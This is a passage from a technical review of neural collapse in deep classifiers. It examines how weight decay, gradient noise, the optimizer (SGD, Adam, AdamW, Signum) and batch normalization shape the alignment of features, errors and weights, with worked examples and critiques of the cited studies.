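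The condition was tested on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with three types of starting weights and many learning rates. Most networks with high test accuracy collapsed, but some with comparable accuracy and nearly zero training error did not. The feature terms aligned with WᵀW only in the collapsed networks. NC1 and NC3 together require this alignment, so the result confirms that the condition separates the two groups but not that it causes collapse.

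All of these runs used weight decay of λ = 0.0005, which allows the supposedly constant matrix to change. The learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to about 1.8, so the amount of decay differed greatly between runs. For a pair of linear layers, assuming momentum multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, as is usual, decay would remove about 5 per cent of the initial imbalance during the first 120 epochs on CIFAR10 at the lowest rate, and practically all of it at a rate of 0.1. Decay may therefore help to determine which networks meet the condition, but Seleznova and colleagues did not vary λ to test this.

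Seleznova and colleagues also assume that the trained network's kernel has class blocks. They cite evidence that these blocks form early in training, but note that kernel values in real networks vary widely within each block. Their theory explains how class structure passes from the kernel to the features and the classifier, but not how it arises in the kernel from the images and labels.

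## Gradient noise, weight decay and the alignment of features, errors and weights

The theories of training described so far rely on special structure, such as linear layers at the end of the network or class blocks in the tangent kernel. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose that training aligns the features, errors and weights with one another in every fully connected layer, whatever the task, the loss or the rest of the network. They call this the canonical representation hypothesis and attribute the alignment to the opposing effects of gradient noise and weight decay.

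### Six relations in one layer

A layer computes z = Wh. On its input side are the features h and the error Wᵀδ, and on its output side are the pre-activations z and the error δ. Each of these vectors has a second-moment matrix, and the weights give one more matrix for each side:

| Side | Features | Errors | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | average of hhᵀ | average of (Wᵀδ)(Wᵀδ)ᵀ | WᵀW |
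| Output | average of zzᵀ | average of δδᵀ | WWᵀ |

The hypothesis is that the three matrices in each row are proportional. Three matrices form three pairs, so there are six relations in all.

The three-class classifier used earlier to illustrate the stationarity equation satisfies all six. Every image there has probability 0.99 on its correct class, the class means form a simplex frame, and the rows of W are 10 times those means. The three output-side matrices are all multiples of

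```
 2  −1  −1
−1   2  −1
−1  −1   2
```

and the three input-side matrices are multiples of the identity within the plane of the class means. In this example the alignment follows from collapse and from errors that are symmetric across classes. The hypothesis doesn't involve classes or labels, so it also applies to regression and language models.

### How noise expands and decay contracts

Suppose an image has a pre-activation of 2, and a random gradient step moves it up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The average pre-activation stays at 2, but the average of its square rises from 4 to (2.01² + 1.99²)/2 = 4.0001. Random steps therefore increase second moments, while weight decay shrinks them.

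Ziyin and colleagues work this out for one SGD step on a single image. The step changes W by −η(δhᵀ + λW). If the features h stay the same, it changes the image's z by −η(sδ + λz), where s = ‖h‖². To leading order, zzᵀ then changes by

−ηs(δzᵀ + zδᵀ) − 2ηλzzᵀ + η²s²δδᵀ.

The terms come from the loss gradient, the weight decay and the finite size of the step. Ziyin and colleagues assume that s is the same for every image and that these changes average to zero late in training. Writing avg for the average over images, this gives

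2λ·avg(zzᵀ) = −s·avg(δzᵀ + zδᵀ) + ηs²·avg(δδᵀ).

They then add two conditions. If the average update of W is zero, the stationarity equation gives avg(δzᵀ) = −λWWᵀ, so the gradient term equals 2sλWWᵀ. If WWᵀ also stays constant on average, the average of the squared updates must be zero, which gives

s·avg(δδᵀ) = λ²WWᵀ.

Substituting both results into the balance gives

avg(zzᵀ) = s(1 + ηλ/2)·WWᵀ,

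so all three output-side matrices are proportional. The proof for the input side swaps the roles of features and errors, and assumes that ‖δ‖² is the same for every image.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, ηλ/2 is 0.000025. The noise term therefore contributes almost nothing to the size of the pre-activations, and nearly all of the expansion that offsets weight decay comes from the loss gradient. Noise matters mainly in the condition on WWᵀ, where it must match a decay term of size λ².

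### Where the assumptions fail

The average of the squared updates is zero only if every update is zero. By the earlier argument about why minibatch training keeps moving the weights, this can't happen for a useful classifier with three or more classes trained on one image at a time. The full proof therefore doesn't cover that case. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of SGD updates doesn't reach zero unless the batches are large enough. They consider this a main reason the hypothesis can fail, especially in early layers.

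The three-class example shows that the relations can hold without this condition, since its single-image updates are not zero but all six proportionalities are exact. However, the derivation predicts avg(zzᵀ) ≈ s·WWᵀ, which is twice the true matrix. With C classes in a simplex frame, the prediction is too large by a factor of C − 1. This is because the derivation includes only the effect of each step on the image used for that step. Steps on images of other classes partly undo the resulting change in that image's pre-activations.

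The assumption of equal error sizes is also doubtful. An image with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a squared error length of 0.14, while one with (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) has 0.00015, about 1/900 as much. Ziyin and colleagues found signs of a related problem in their own networks. When they plotted the entries of the feature matrix against those of the error matrix, the points formed three branches, whereas their theory predicts one.

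A small λ causes a different problem, because the equation s·avg(δδᵀ) = λ²WWᵀ then makes the error matrix much smaller than the weight matrix. With λ = 0.0005 and s near one, it is millions of times smaller. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may take impractically long to align matrices of such different sizes. When λ is small, they expect strong relations only between pre-activations and weights on the output side, and between errors and weights on the input side. Both relations would also hold in an untrained layer whose input features and output errors were spread equally in all directions, so on their own they are weak evidence of learning.

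A later paper keeps the noise but asks only that the sizes of the weights settle. For a ReLU network without biases, the loss gradient changes the squared norm of every layer at the same rate, because scaling up any one layer has the same effect on the output. Differences between layers therefore come only from decay and noise. At rest,

‖W_i‖² − ‖W_j‖² = (η/2λ)·(average ‖G_i‖² − average ‖G_j‖²),

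where G_i is the batch gradient of layer i. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive this from an effective loss that includes the first-order effect of finite steps. When η is very small, the layers have equal norms, as in balanced networks. When λ is zero, they have equal squared gradients instead, and practical training lies between the two. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the factor η/2λ is 100, so a difference of 0.01 in squared gradients sustains a difference of 1 in squared weights. This form of the balance between noise and decay doesn't require zero variance, but it fixes only the sizes of the layers and not their directions.

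### Power laws when only some relations hold

If two relations hold on the same side of a layer, the third follows. One relation on each side gives something weaker. Suppose W has singular values 2 and 1, the output errors match the weights, and the input features match the input errors. Passing through W, in either direction, multiplies a second moment by the squared singular value:

| Second moment | Direction with singular value 2 | Direction with singular value 1 |
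| --- | --- | --- |
| Output errors | 4 | 1 |
| Input errors | 16 | 1 |
| Input features | 16 | 1 |
| Pre-activations | 64 | 1 |

The pre-activation values are the cubes of the output-error values, since 64 = 4³. Ziyin and colleagues prove that any pairing of one input-side and one output-side relation leads to such power laws, with exponents between −1 and 3, though the laws may hold only within a subspace. They call each combination a phase and count at least 22. With a negative exponent, the layer shrinks the directions in which its input varies most, as linear regression does when it divides by the covariance of the inputs.

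If all six relations hold, the second moment of the input features along each singular direction of W is proportional to σ², where σ is the corresponding singular value. The second moment of the pre-activations is then proportional to σ⁴, but the relations also require it to be proportional to σ². All the nonzero singular values must therefore be equal, so W only rotates and rescales the features that it doesn't discard. A collapsed network with equally spaced class means has this property, but the lower-rank graph solution of Súkeník and colleagues doesn't, so weight decay can favour a solution that violates the hypothesis.

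### Measurements

Ziyin and colleagues measured alignment by the correlation between the entries of two matrices. They scaled every feature and error vector to length one and subtracted the mean, because this gave the strongest alignment in pilot experiments. Scaling removes differences in length, which the proof assumes are absent, so this test is easier than comparing the raw second moments. In the transformer described below, the raw matrices gave similar but more variable results.

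A correlation between two matrices also needs a baseline, since it can be high simply because most entries of both are zero. For example, two 100 × 100 diagonal matrices with diagonal entries drawn independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 have a correlation of about 0.92. A high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of alignment when the units of a layer are nearly uncorrelated.

The main classification test used a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs to 94 per cent test accuracy. Alignments in its two fully connected layers, computed on test images, exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising.

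For controlled comparisons, the researchers trained fully connected networks to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network. With strong weight decay, all six relations held well across the five hidden layers. With weak decay, at least one relation held on each side, and the strongest were those the theory predicts. In runs with λ between 0.000001 and 0.0001, layers with lower-rank features had better aligned features and errors. Later layers were generally better aligned than earlier ones, and stronger decay always improved alignment. Larger batches improved alignment in later layers but worsened it in earlier ones.

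The largest network was a transformer with six layers, eight attention heads per layer and 100 million parameters, trained on web text with Adam and λ = 0.0001. The researchers compared the feature and error covariances at each head's output. The two covariances were more strongly aligned than those of different heads, with an alignment well above the 0.14 for random matrices of similar rank. The feature eigenvalues scaled as roughly the third power of the error eigenvalues in the first layer, the second power in the next, and the first power from the third layer on. The theory allows all three exponents, but the power-law plots can't establish how the weights relate to the features and errors, because they show only features against errors and several phases predict an exponent of one.

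They also trained a ResNet-18 without labels, by teaching it to recognize altered copies of the same image. Features and errors aligned well in its fully connected layers and less well in its convolutional ones. They limit the hypothesis to fully connected layers.

A follow-up, *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2025), considers any learning rule combined with weight decay. Once the weights stop changing on average, the rule's average update must equal λW to offset the decay. The inner product of W with the average of zhᵀ is the average of ‖z‖², which is positive. The average update therefore points partly along zhᵀ, the direction of Hebbian learning, in which connections grow between units that are active together. This holds even for rules that learn nothing, so some alignment between activity and updates results from weight decay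 and is little evidence of how the network learned. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, an example gradient update had a cosine of 0.93 with the Hebbian one at λ = 0.05, and 0.05 without decay. That λ is a hundred times the value in most of the collapse experiments.

### How close the hypothesis is to neural collapse

Ziyin and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in the last layer if the network's output for every training image is the same multiple of its one-hot label and avg(δδᵀ) is proportional to the identity.

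The hypothesis implies collapse in two steps. Images of one class have the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that W maps to zero. Since avg(hhᵀ) is proportional to WᵀW, the features have no component in those directions, which gives NC1. For balanced classes with one-hot outputs, avg(zzᵀ) is a multiple of the identity, and so is WWᵀ. The rows of W are then perpendicular and equally long, and each class mean is a multiple of the row for that class. The condition on the errors is needed for the converse, that a collapsed network also satisfies the relations involving errors.

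This condition cannot hold exactly with softmax and cross-entropy. The entries of p − y sum to zero for every image, so avg(δδᵀ) multiplied by the vector of ones gives zero, whereas the identity leaves that vector unchanged. In the three-class example, avg(δδᵀ) is a multiple of the table of 2s and −1s above, which has eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0. The condition can therefore hold only in the C − 1 directions perpendicular to the vector of ones. It can hold exactly under squared error without a bias, where the error at a collapsed optimum is nonzero only for the correct class.

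As evidence for the condition, Ziyin and colleagues report that the covariance of their ResNet-18's output errors became proportional to the identity. With ten classes and cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task, symmetric errors would make each off-diagonal entry −1/9 of a diagonal one, which is easy to overlook in a picture of the matrix. The paper's alignment measure would not detect the difference, because it ignores any constant added to all entries of a matrix. For example, the identity and the table of 2s and −1s have a correlation of exactly 1.

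The proof also treats NC2 as saying that the class means are perpendicular, but in the original definition the centred means form a simplex frame. The two differ by the global mean, which has length 0.32 for ten perpendicular class means of length one. Without centring, avg(hhᵀ) has ten equal nonzero eigenvalues, one of them along the global mean. In a collapsed cross-entropy network at a stationary point, the classifier's rows add up to zero, so WᵀW has only nine nonzero eigenvalues. The raw feature matrix therefore can't be proportional to the weight matrix unless the global mean is zero, which is impossible with ReLU features. Once we subtract the global mean, a collapsed network with symmetric errors satisfies all six relations, and the matrices in them have rank C − 1.

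### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz is a conjectured alternative to the stationarity formula for WᵀW that uses gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and others proposed that WᵀW is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product. For a given layer, this matrix is the outer product of each output's gradient with itself, summed over the outputs and averaged over the images, where the gradients are taken with respect to the layer's input features. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change in the features affects the outputs most.

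In a deep linear network, we can derive the exponent in the neural feature ansatz. If L balanced layers all have singular value 2 along matching directions, the whole network has singular value 2^L, and its average gradient outer product has eigenvalue 4^L. The first layer's WᵀW has eigenvalue 4, the L-th root of 4^L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the exponent is 1/L for any number of linear layers. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay balances them, so the ansatz still holds in the limit of long training. In their example with five linear layers, the cosine between the two sides of the ansatz rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it.

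Tansley and colleagues also give a ReLU network in which no power works. The target is the sum of the positive parts of two inputs, and the inputs fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. A network with two hidden units and no biases can fit the target only if each unit reads one input, which makes WᵀW the identity when the two units have equal scale. Both units are active in a quarter of cases, so the average gradient outer product is

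```
0.50  0.25
0.25  0.50
```

with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. No positive power makes these equal. Adding a third hidden unit that the output ignores can make the ansatz hold exactly, but weight decay would shrink the weights of such a unit to zero.

Ziyin and colleagues object that the ansatz depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we multiply one output by 10 and have the loss divide it by 10 again, training and W don't change, but that output counts 100 times as much in the average gradient outer product. The input-side relation between errors and weights avoids this problem because the derivative of the loss stays the same. They call this relation the equivariant version of the ansatz. The two versions coincide when avg(δδᵀ) at the network's output is proportional to the identity.

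Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the stationarity formula for WᵀW matched trained weights better than the ansatz. It generally outperformed the equivariant version too. The formula is less useful before convergence, because its correlation with the weights was low for most of training and then rose sharply. Their counterexample to the ansatz uses a two-layer network with squared activations and the target 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), where the output changes only with x₁ and x₂, so the average gradient outer product concentrates on those two coordinates. To fit the rare remaining inputs, the network needs much larger weights on x₃ and x₄. After a million steps of Adam, the cosine with WᵀW was below 0.07 for the ansatz and 0.994 for the stationarity formula.

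The example also contradicts the canonical representation hypothesis. The first layer's features are the inputs, so avg(hhᵀ) is concentrated on x₁ and x₂, while WᵀW is concentrated on x₃ and x₄. Even when the weights are at rest under weight decay, these two matrices need not align if rare examples determine the weights.

Researchers still use the ansatz as a working approximation. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), for example, relies on it in a kernel method for mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

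### What the weights do to within-class variation

If the weights emphasize the directions that affect the output, multiplying by them should shrink the differences between images of one class. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues tested this in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) by splitting each fully connected layer into two parts. They wrote W as USVᵀ, where S contains the singular values and U and V contain the singular directions. The first part, SVᵀ, stretches or shrinks the features along the input directions. The second part rotates the result with U and applies the nonlinear function. Rotation doesn't change the simpler NC1 ratio, so measuring the ratio after SVᵀ captures the effect of the whole weight matrix.

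In fully connected networks, VGG and ResNet trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, multiplication by SVᵀ produced most of the fall in this ratio, and the nonlinearity contributed much less. Beaglehole and colleagues still regard the nonlinearity as crucial, because without it the network couldn't fit the data.

The weights are less directly linked to the average gradient outer product. Its correlation with WᵀW averaged 0.74 both for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and for fully connected networks on MNIST, compared with about 0.04 for random directions at this width. The weights may therefore have structure that the gradient matrix doesn't capture. All of these networks started from small weights, the setting in which the ansatz holds most consistently. The class means approached a regular arrangement only in the last layer.

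A model trained without backpropagation gives stronger evidence that the gradient matrix can produce collapse on its own. At each layer, Beaglehole and colleagues fit the labels by kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between images. They then multiply the features by the square root of the regression's average gradient outer product, apply a random nonlinear map, and repeat. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the features were close to a simplex frame after 18 layers. All the improvement in NC1 came from multiplying by the gradient matrix, and the random maps made NC1 worse.

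The linear case shows why this works. If a linear predictor f(x) = βᵀx fits every one-hot label y exactly, its average gradient outer product is ββᵀ. Multiplying an image by this matrix gives ββᵀx = βy, which is the same for every image of a class, so the features collapse in one step. Beaglehole and colleagues prove a gradual version, in which the distance from collapse shrinks by a constant factor per layer, up to a small error. The proof assumes kernels that are nearly linear on the data and at least as many input dimensions as training images.

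## Controlled experiments on weight decay and the optimizer

In the theories of training, weight decay erases old updates, balances neighbouring layers and limits the size of weights and features. Most of the supporting experiments used one optimizer and only a few values of λ. Zhao and colleagues varied both across 3,888 training runs.

The experiments used ResNet9 and VGG9, small versions of two standard image classifiers, trained with cross-entropy on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. Each run lasted 200 passes through the data, with batches of 128. The optimizers were SGD, Adam and Signum, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Each had a version with coupled weight decay and one with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. The decoupled versions are SGDW, AdamW and SignumW.

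For each of the six, the grid contained three learning rates, six momentum values and six values of λ, including zero. The analysis uses only the runs that reached 99 per cent training accuracy, about 2,500 in all. Very strong decay prevented some of the others from training at all.

### Training with and without decay

In general, the collapse metrics fell as λ rose, up to the point where the network no longer trained. To check whether collapse was just slower without decay, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST for longer, using SGD and λ = 0. The network fitted every training image within 40 passes. After 2,000 passes, NC1, NC2 and NC3 were still about 0.2, 0.55 and 0.7, only slightly lower than after 200. The best SGD run with decay reached 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 in 200 passes.

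This comparison gives decay an advantage, because the best decayed run came from a large grid and used λ = 0.05, a hundred times the usual value, while the undecayed runs covered only a few momentum values at one learning rate. But SGD with the 2020 settings, including λ = 0.0005, still ended at 0.05, 0.29 and 0.35. These runs are the basis for the claim that collapse needs decay in training of practical length. Zhao and colleagues leave open what would happen in the limit.

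Changing λ also affects training in ways that have little to do with class means. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay slows the growth of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and can lower the level at which that eigenvalue settles.

Like weight decay, higher momentum β lowered the metrics in SGD runs with nonzero λ, and the effect was larger at higher λ. Two runs with λ = 0.005 and momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss, but the run with momentum 0.9 ended much closer to collapse. Zhao and colleagues infer that momentum does more than make the loss fall faster.

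Much of this could be an effect of weight decay. With coupled decay, momentum multiplies the rate of decay by about 1/(1 − β), which is 3.3 for β = 0.7 and 10 for β = 0.9, so weights decayed about three times as fast in the run with β = 0.9. In the runs without decay, lower momentum gave slightly lower NC1, NC2 and NC3, which supports this reading.

### Four optimizers under the same settings

The next table gives the final metrics for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, with the settings of the 2020 study. NC0 is again the length of the sum of the classifier's rows.

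| Optimizer | Decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

NC0 started near 1.8 in all four runs. It fell under SGD, SGDW and Adam, and tripled under AdamW. The gap was even larger between Signum, which ended with an NC0 of 0.78, and SignumW, which ended with 3,186. SignumW's class means were also further from a simplex frame after training than before.

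Decoupled decay did worse than coupled decay in every pair, but for different reasons with SGD and Adam. Both reasons follow from how each optimizer treats the sum of the classifier's rows.

### Why the sum of the rows depends on the optimizer

The entries of p − y sum to zero for every image, so each column of the classifier's gradient also sums to zero. In the three-class example at the start, the columns of δhᵀ were (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). An SGD step along such a gradient cannot change the sum of the rows of W, so only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any network that ends in a linear classifier and trains on cross-entropy.

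With decoupled decay, momentum makes no difference to this sum, because a running sum of gradients also has zero column sums. On FashionMNIST, with 469 batches per pass, η = 0.0679, λ = 0.0005 and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, the formula implies that 31 per cent of the original sum should remain after 200 passes. This agrees with the table, where NC0 for SGDW fell by 68.9 per cent. Coupled decay with momentum of 0.9 acts about ten times as fast and should leave almost nothing, which agrees with the SGD row.

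SGDW did badly in the table because its decay was too weak, and stronger decay corrects this. The SGDW run with the lowest NC3 used λ = 0.05 and ended with NC1 at 0.01, NC2 at 0.15 and NC3 at 0.10. This was the lowest NC3 among the best runs of SGD, SGDW, Adam and AdamW.

Adam and Signum are different because they rescale each entry of the gradient separately. Signum keeps only the signs, so the column (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2), which sums to 0, becomes (−1, 1, 1), which sums to 1. With ten classes, one negative entry and nine positive ones sum to 8. Every step then pushes the sum of the rows in the same direction. Adam's rescaling has a similar but milder effect.

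Zhao and colleagues analyse the extreme case, gradient descent that uses only signs. They fix the features at a perfect simplex frame, with one image per class, and train only the classifier, starting from zero. The loss gradient then has the same signs at every step. With decoupled decay, W settles at 1/λ times a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. For three classes this matrix is

```
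 1  −1  −1
−1   1  −1
−1  −1   1
```

In general, each column of W adds up to −(C − 2)/λ, so NC0 rises from zero to a positive constant.

With coupled decay, the optimizer takes the sign of G + λW. At first W is small and training proceeds as before. Once an entry of λW outgrows the matching entry of G, the sign flips and the weight turns back. Each weight ends up hovering around the value at which G = −λW, which is the stationarity equation. Since the columns of G add up to zero, those of W must nearly do so too. The hovering is as wide as the step size, so the sum vanishes only if the learning rate goes to zero, and Zhao and colleagues prove that a suitable schedule exists. (Their summary table has the two results for sign descent the wrong way round. The abstract, the theorems and the proofs agree with the account here.)

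In a small simulation with a fully connected network trained by sign descent, NC0 rose and then fell with coupled decay, as predicted, and settled at a positive value with decoupled decay. Adam and AdamW gave similar but smoother results.

### A component that softmax ignores

In this model, decoupled decay produces the collapsed classifier plus a component that never affects a prediction. If we subtract the average row of the limiting matrix from every row, the result is an exact simplex frame, aligned with the class means. With ten classes, the average row accounts for 64 per cent of the matrix's squared norm, but softmax cancels its effect. Because of the average row, the matrix looks like a clear failure of NC3. Its inner product with the simplex frame is 0.6 when both have unit norm, which gives an NC3 of 0.89.

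Zhao and colleagues compute NC3 from the raw rows, as the 2020 study did, so some of the high NC3 under AdamW may come from this harmless component. Their AdamW run with the lowest NC3, the case of partial collapse described earlier, is consistent with this explanation. Measuring NC3 again after centring the rows would show how much misalignment remains.

The same problem affects a disagreement about AdamW. Harun and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AdamW leads to collapse, based on NC3 values around 0.5. Zhao and colleagues call such values misleading because NC0 was growing in comparable runs. Both positions can be right if one concerns the classifier's decisions and the other its raw weights.

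### From AdamW to Adam in small steps

To isolate the effect of coupling, Zhao and colleagues built an optimizer that applies both coupled and decoupled weight decay. They trained a ResNet9 on MNIST with momentum of 0.9 and a total λ of 0.0005, and shifted the total step by step from decoupled to coupled decay. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly as the coupled share grew. Validation accuracy hardly changed, so the collapse metrics were of little use for predicting how well these networks would do on new images.

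However, the strength of the decay can change even when the total λ is fixed, because Adam divides the coupled term by the typical size of the gradient. A coupled λ of 0.0005 shrinks a weight whose gradients have a typical size of 0.001 about as fast as a decoupled λ of 0.5 does. Gradients become small late in training, so moving decay into the coupled part also makes the decay stronger.

The main grid helps separate the effect of decay strength from the effect of coupling, because it included AdamW with λ up to 10. The AdamW run with the lowest NC3 used λ = 5. At that strength the clusters were as tight and the class means as evenly spaced as with any other optimizer, but NC0 stayed high. So the strength of the decay seems to explain most of the difference in NC1 and NC2, while the coupling matters for the sum of the rows and for the part of NC3 that depends on that sum.

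The difference between Adam and AdamW remained when Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST for 2,000 passes. Some of the AdamW runs improved in NC1 and NC2, but NC0 and NC3 barely changed. In an unconstrained feature model with 512 features, ten classes and 10,000 images, NC0 and NC3 were at least ten times as large with AdamW as with Adam or SGD. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 passes also came closer to full collapse with Adam than with AdamW.

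The results for a small vision transformer on CIFAR10 were less clear. With both Adam and AdamW, NC0 first rose and then fell as λ increased, and NC3 was lowest at intermediate values. Zhao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They kept runs with training accuracy as low as 50 per cent, so many of the networks may have been far from the stage of training at which collapse normally appears.

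All of these measurements concern the last layer. The zero-sum argument also applies only there, because the errors that reach a hidden layer need not add up to zero over its units. The argument also depends on cross-entropy, because under squared error a component shared by all the logits changes the loss, so training constrains it. This study did not test how coupling affects the low-rank structure of hidden weight matrices.

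### Batch normalization and the size of the features

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, study a design in which ordinary weight decay penalizes the features directly, as the unconstrained feature model assumes. They place batch normalization just before the classifier, with a learned scale γₖ for each feature and no learned shift. Each feature then has mean zero and standard deviation γₖ over the batch, whatever the earlier layers do. The average squared length of the feature vectors therefore equals the sum of the γₖ², so weight decay on the scales penalizes the size of the features.

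Their theorem concerns networks whose loss, including the penalty on γ and W, is within ε of its minimum. If the lengths of the features and of the classifier are limited, a collapsed arrangement has the lowest cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so scattering the logits of a class around their average can only raise the loss. A network close to the minimum can therefore have only a little scatter. The amount depends on the curvature of the loss, which becomes exponentially small as the logits grow. A larger λ keeps features and weights smaller, so the loss stays more curved and the same ε allows less scatter.

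In the formal result, all but a fraction δ of the classes have an average cosine between their own images' features of at least

1 − ((C − 1)/C) · √(128ρε(1 − δ)/δ), with ρ = (Ce/λ)^(κC),

where e is 2.718 and κ is a constant that Pan and Cao describe as small but do not specify. Similar bounds cover the cosines between classes and between class means and classifier rows. The bounds do not depend on the optimizer or on the design of the earlier layers.

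The bounds are also extremely loose. With ten classes, λ = 0.0005 and, as a guess, κ = 0.1, the loss would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its minimum to guarantee a cosine of 0.9 in nine of the ten classes. The theorem supports the claim that stronger decay favours collapse at a given distance from the minimum, but it cannot predict whether a particular network will collapse. It also doesn't show that batch normalization is necessary, since Jacot and colleagues prove collapse for networks without it.

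Pan and Cao tested the prediction with λ between 0.0001 and 0.01, training fully connected networks on two artificial four-class problems and VGG networks on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured collapse for the worst class and the worst pair of classes as well as on average. With batch normalization, collapse strengthened fairly steadily as λ rose. Without it, the trend was unstable or reversed. At the same λ, networks with batch normalization were usually more collapsed than those without it.

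The results were mixed on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with small images and 1,000 classes. The results for a ResNet matched the prediction, but in the VGG networks stronger decay made both images of the same class and different classes more alike. Pan and Cao attribute this to optimization difficulties that their theorem does not cover.

Two further tests concerned the feature scale. In the first, Pan and Cao fixed every γₖ at a constant between 0.02 and 1 and kept λ at 0.005. Collapse was stronger at smaller scales in three of four settings and nearly perfect at every scale in the fourth.

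For the second test, *Mathematical Guarantees of Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Loss Through Neural Collapse*, a master's thesis by Pan (2023), compares six-layer networks at seven values of λ. Some had batch normalization with a learned scale, some had it without the scale, and some had no batch normalization. Pronounced collapse appeared only with the learned scale and sufficiently strong decay. The networks with batch normalization but no learned scale classified every training image correctly but collapsed much less at every λ. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because batch normalization without a learned scale fixes the size of the features, so decay cannot shrink them. Without batch normalization, stronger decay weakened collapse, and at λ = 0.007 and 0.01 the networks no longer reached perfect training accuracy.

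Pan also trained 15-layer networks with batch normalization and the learned scale. As λ rose, the nearest-class-mean rule became almost perfectly accurate at earlier layers, which suggests that decay moves collapse towards the input. The geometry improved less evenly. At λ = 0.003 and 0.005, the most similar pair of classes had a positive cosine in many intermediate layers, although the nearest-class-mean rule was perfect there. Training failed at λ = 0.01.

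### Decay in regression

Experiments have also varied weight decay in networks that predict numbers, where the counterpart of collapse is that features vary only in the few directions needed to predict the targets. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* compares ResNet-18 networks trained with weight decay λ of 0.005, 0.0005, 0.00005 and zero to predict speed and steering angle on Carla2D, a set of 50,000 images from a driving simulator.

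Only the network with λ = 0.005 collapsed in its later layers. In the other three, much of the feature variation lay outside the two main directions, and the weights lined up poorly with the features, even though training and test losses were low. Stronger decay also produced weight matrices with lower stable rank, a measure of rank that discounts small singular values.

On SGEMM, the dataset of matrix-multiplication times, the irrelevant feature variation shrank even without decay, which it did not do on the other dataset. On both datasets, the weights and features aligned only with decay. Under squared error without decay, the irrelevant variation can shrink or persist, because the loss does not restrict features in directions that the last layer ignores.

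The runs with weak decay were probably too short to test the stationarity equation. Training used 80 per cent of the images, batches of 128, momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. Over 250 passes, decay with λ = 0.00005 could shrink the starting weights by at most a third, even if the learning rate never fell. With λ = 0.0005, at least 2 per cent of their original size would remain, and more after cuts in the learning rate. The experiment therefore shows that decay matters over 250 passes, but not that it is necessary.

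Too much decay was harmful here as well. On synthetic data, networks with λ = 0.001 had concentrated features and well-aligned weights but larger training and test errors.

### Collapse without any weight decay

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, argue that neural collapse doesn't need explicit regularization. They study the unconstrained feature model trained in infinitely small steps with cross-entropy loss and no penalties. In this setting, only the proportions of the classifier W and the features H can converge.

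Ji and colleagues prove that the margin, the smallest gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one over all images, is at most

(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)/(2(C − 1)√n),

where n is the number of images per class, and that only a collapsed solution with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ reaches this limit. Suppose that four classes, with one image each, form two opposite pairs, and that the two pairs are perpendicular. For the same total squared size, the collapsed solution has a margin one third larger.

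Once the total loss falls below ln 2, every image is correctly classified, and the proportions of W and H approach either collapse or a saddle point of the max-margin problem. The paired arrangement is one such saddle point. The gradient there is parallel to the weights, so training that starts exactly at that point only makes the weights larger. However, Ji and colleagues prove that every uncollapsed arrangement has a nearby one of the same size with a lower loss, so training with some randomness should escape. The analysis applies only after the network has separated the classes. It also covers only a single weight matrix, so it leaves out the lower-rank solutions that deeper stacks can favour.

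They also trained ResNet18 and VGG13 without weight decay on MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The collapse metrics generally fell throughout training, though in some runs the lengths of the classifier's rows stayed slightly uneven. The experiments show that networks can move towards collapse without decay, but not whether decay makes a difference, because there were no comparison runs with it.

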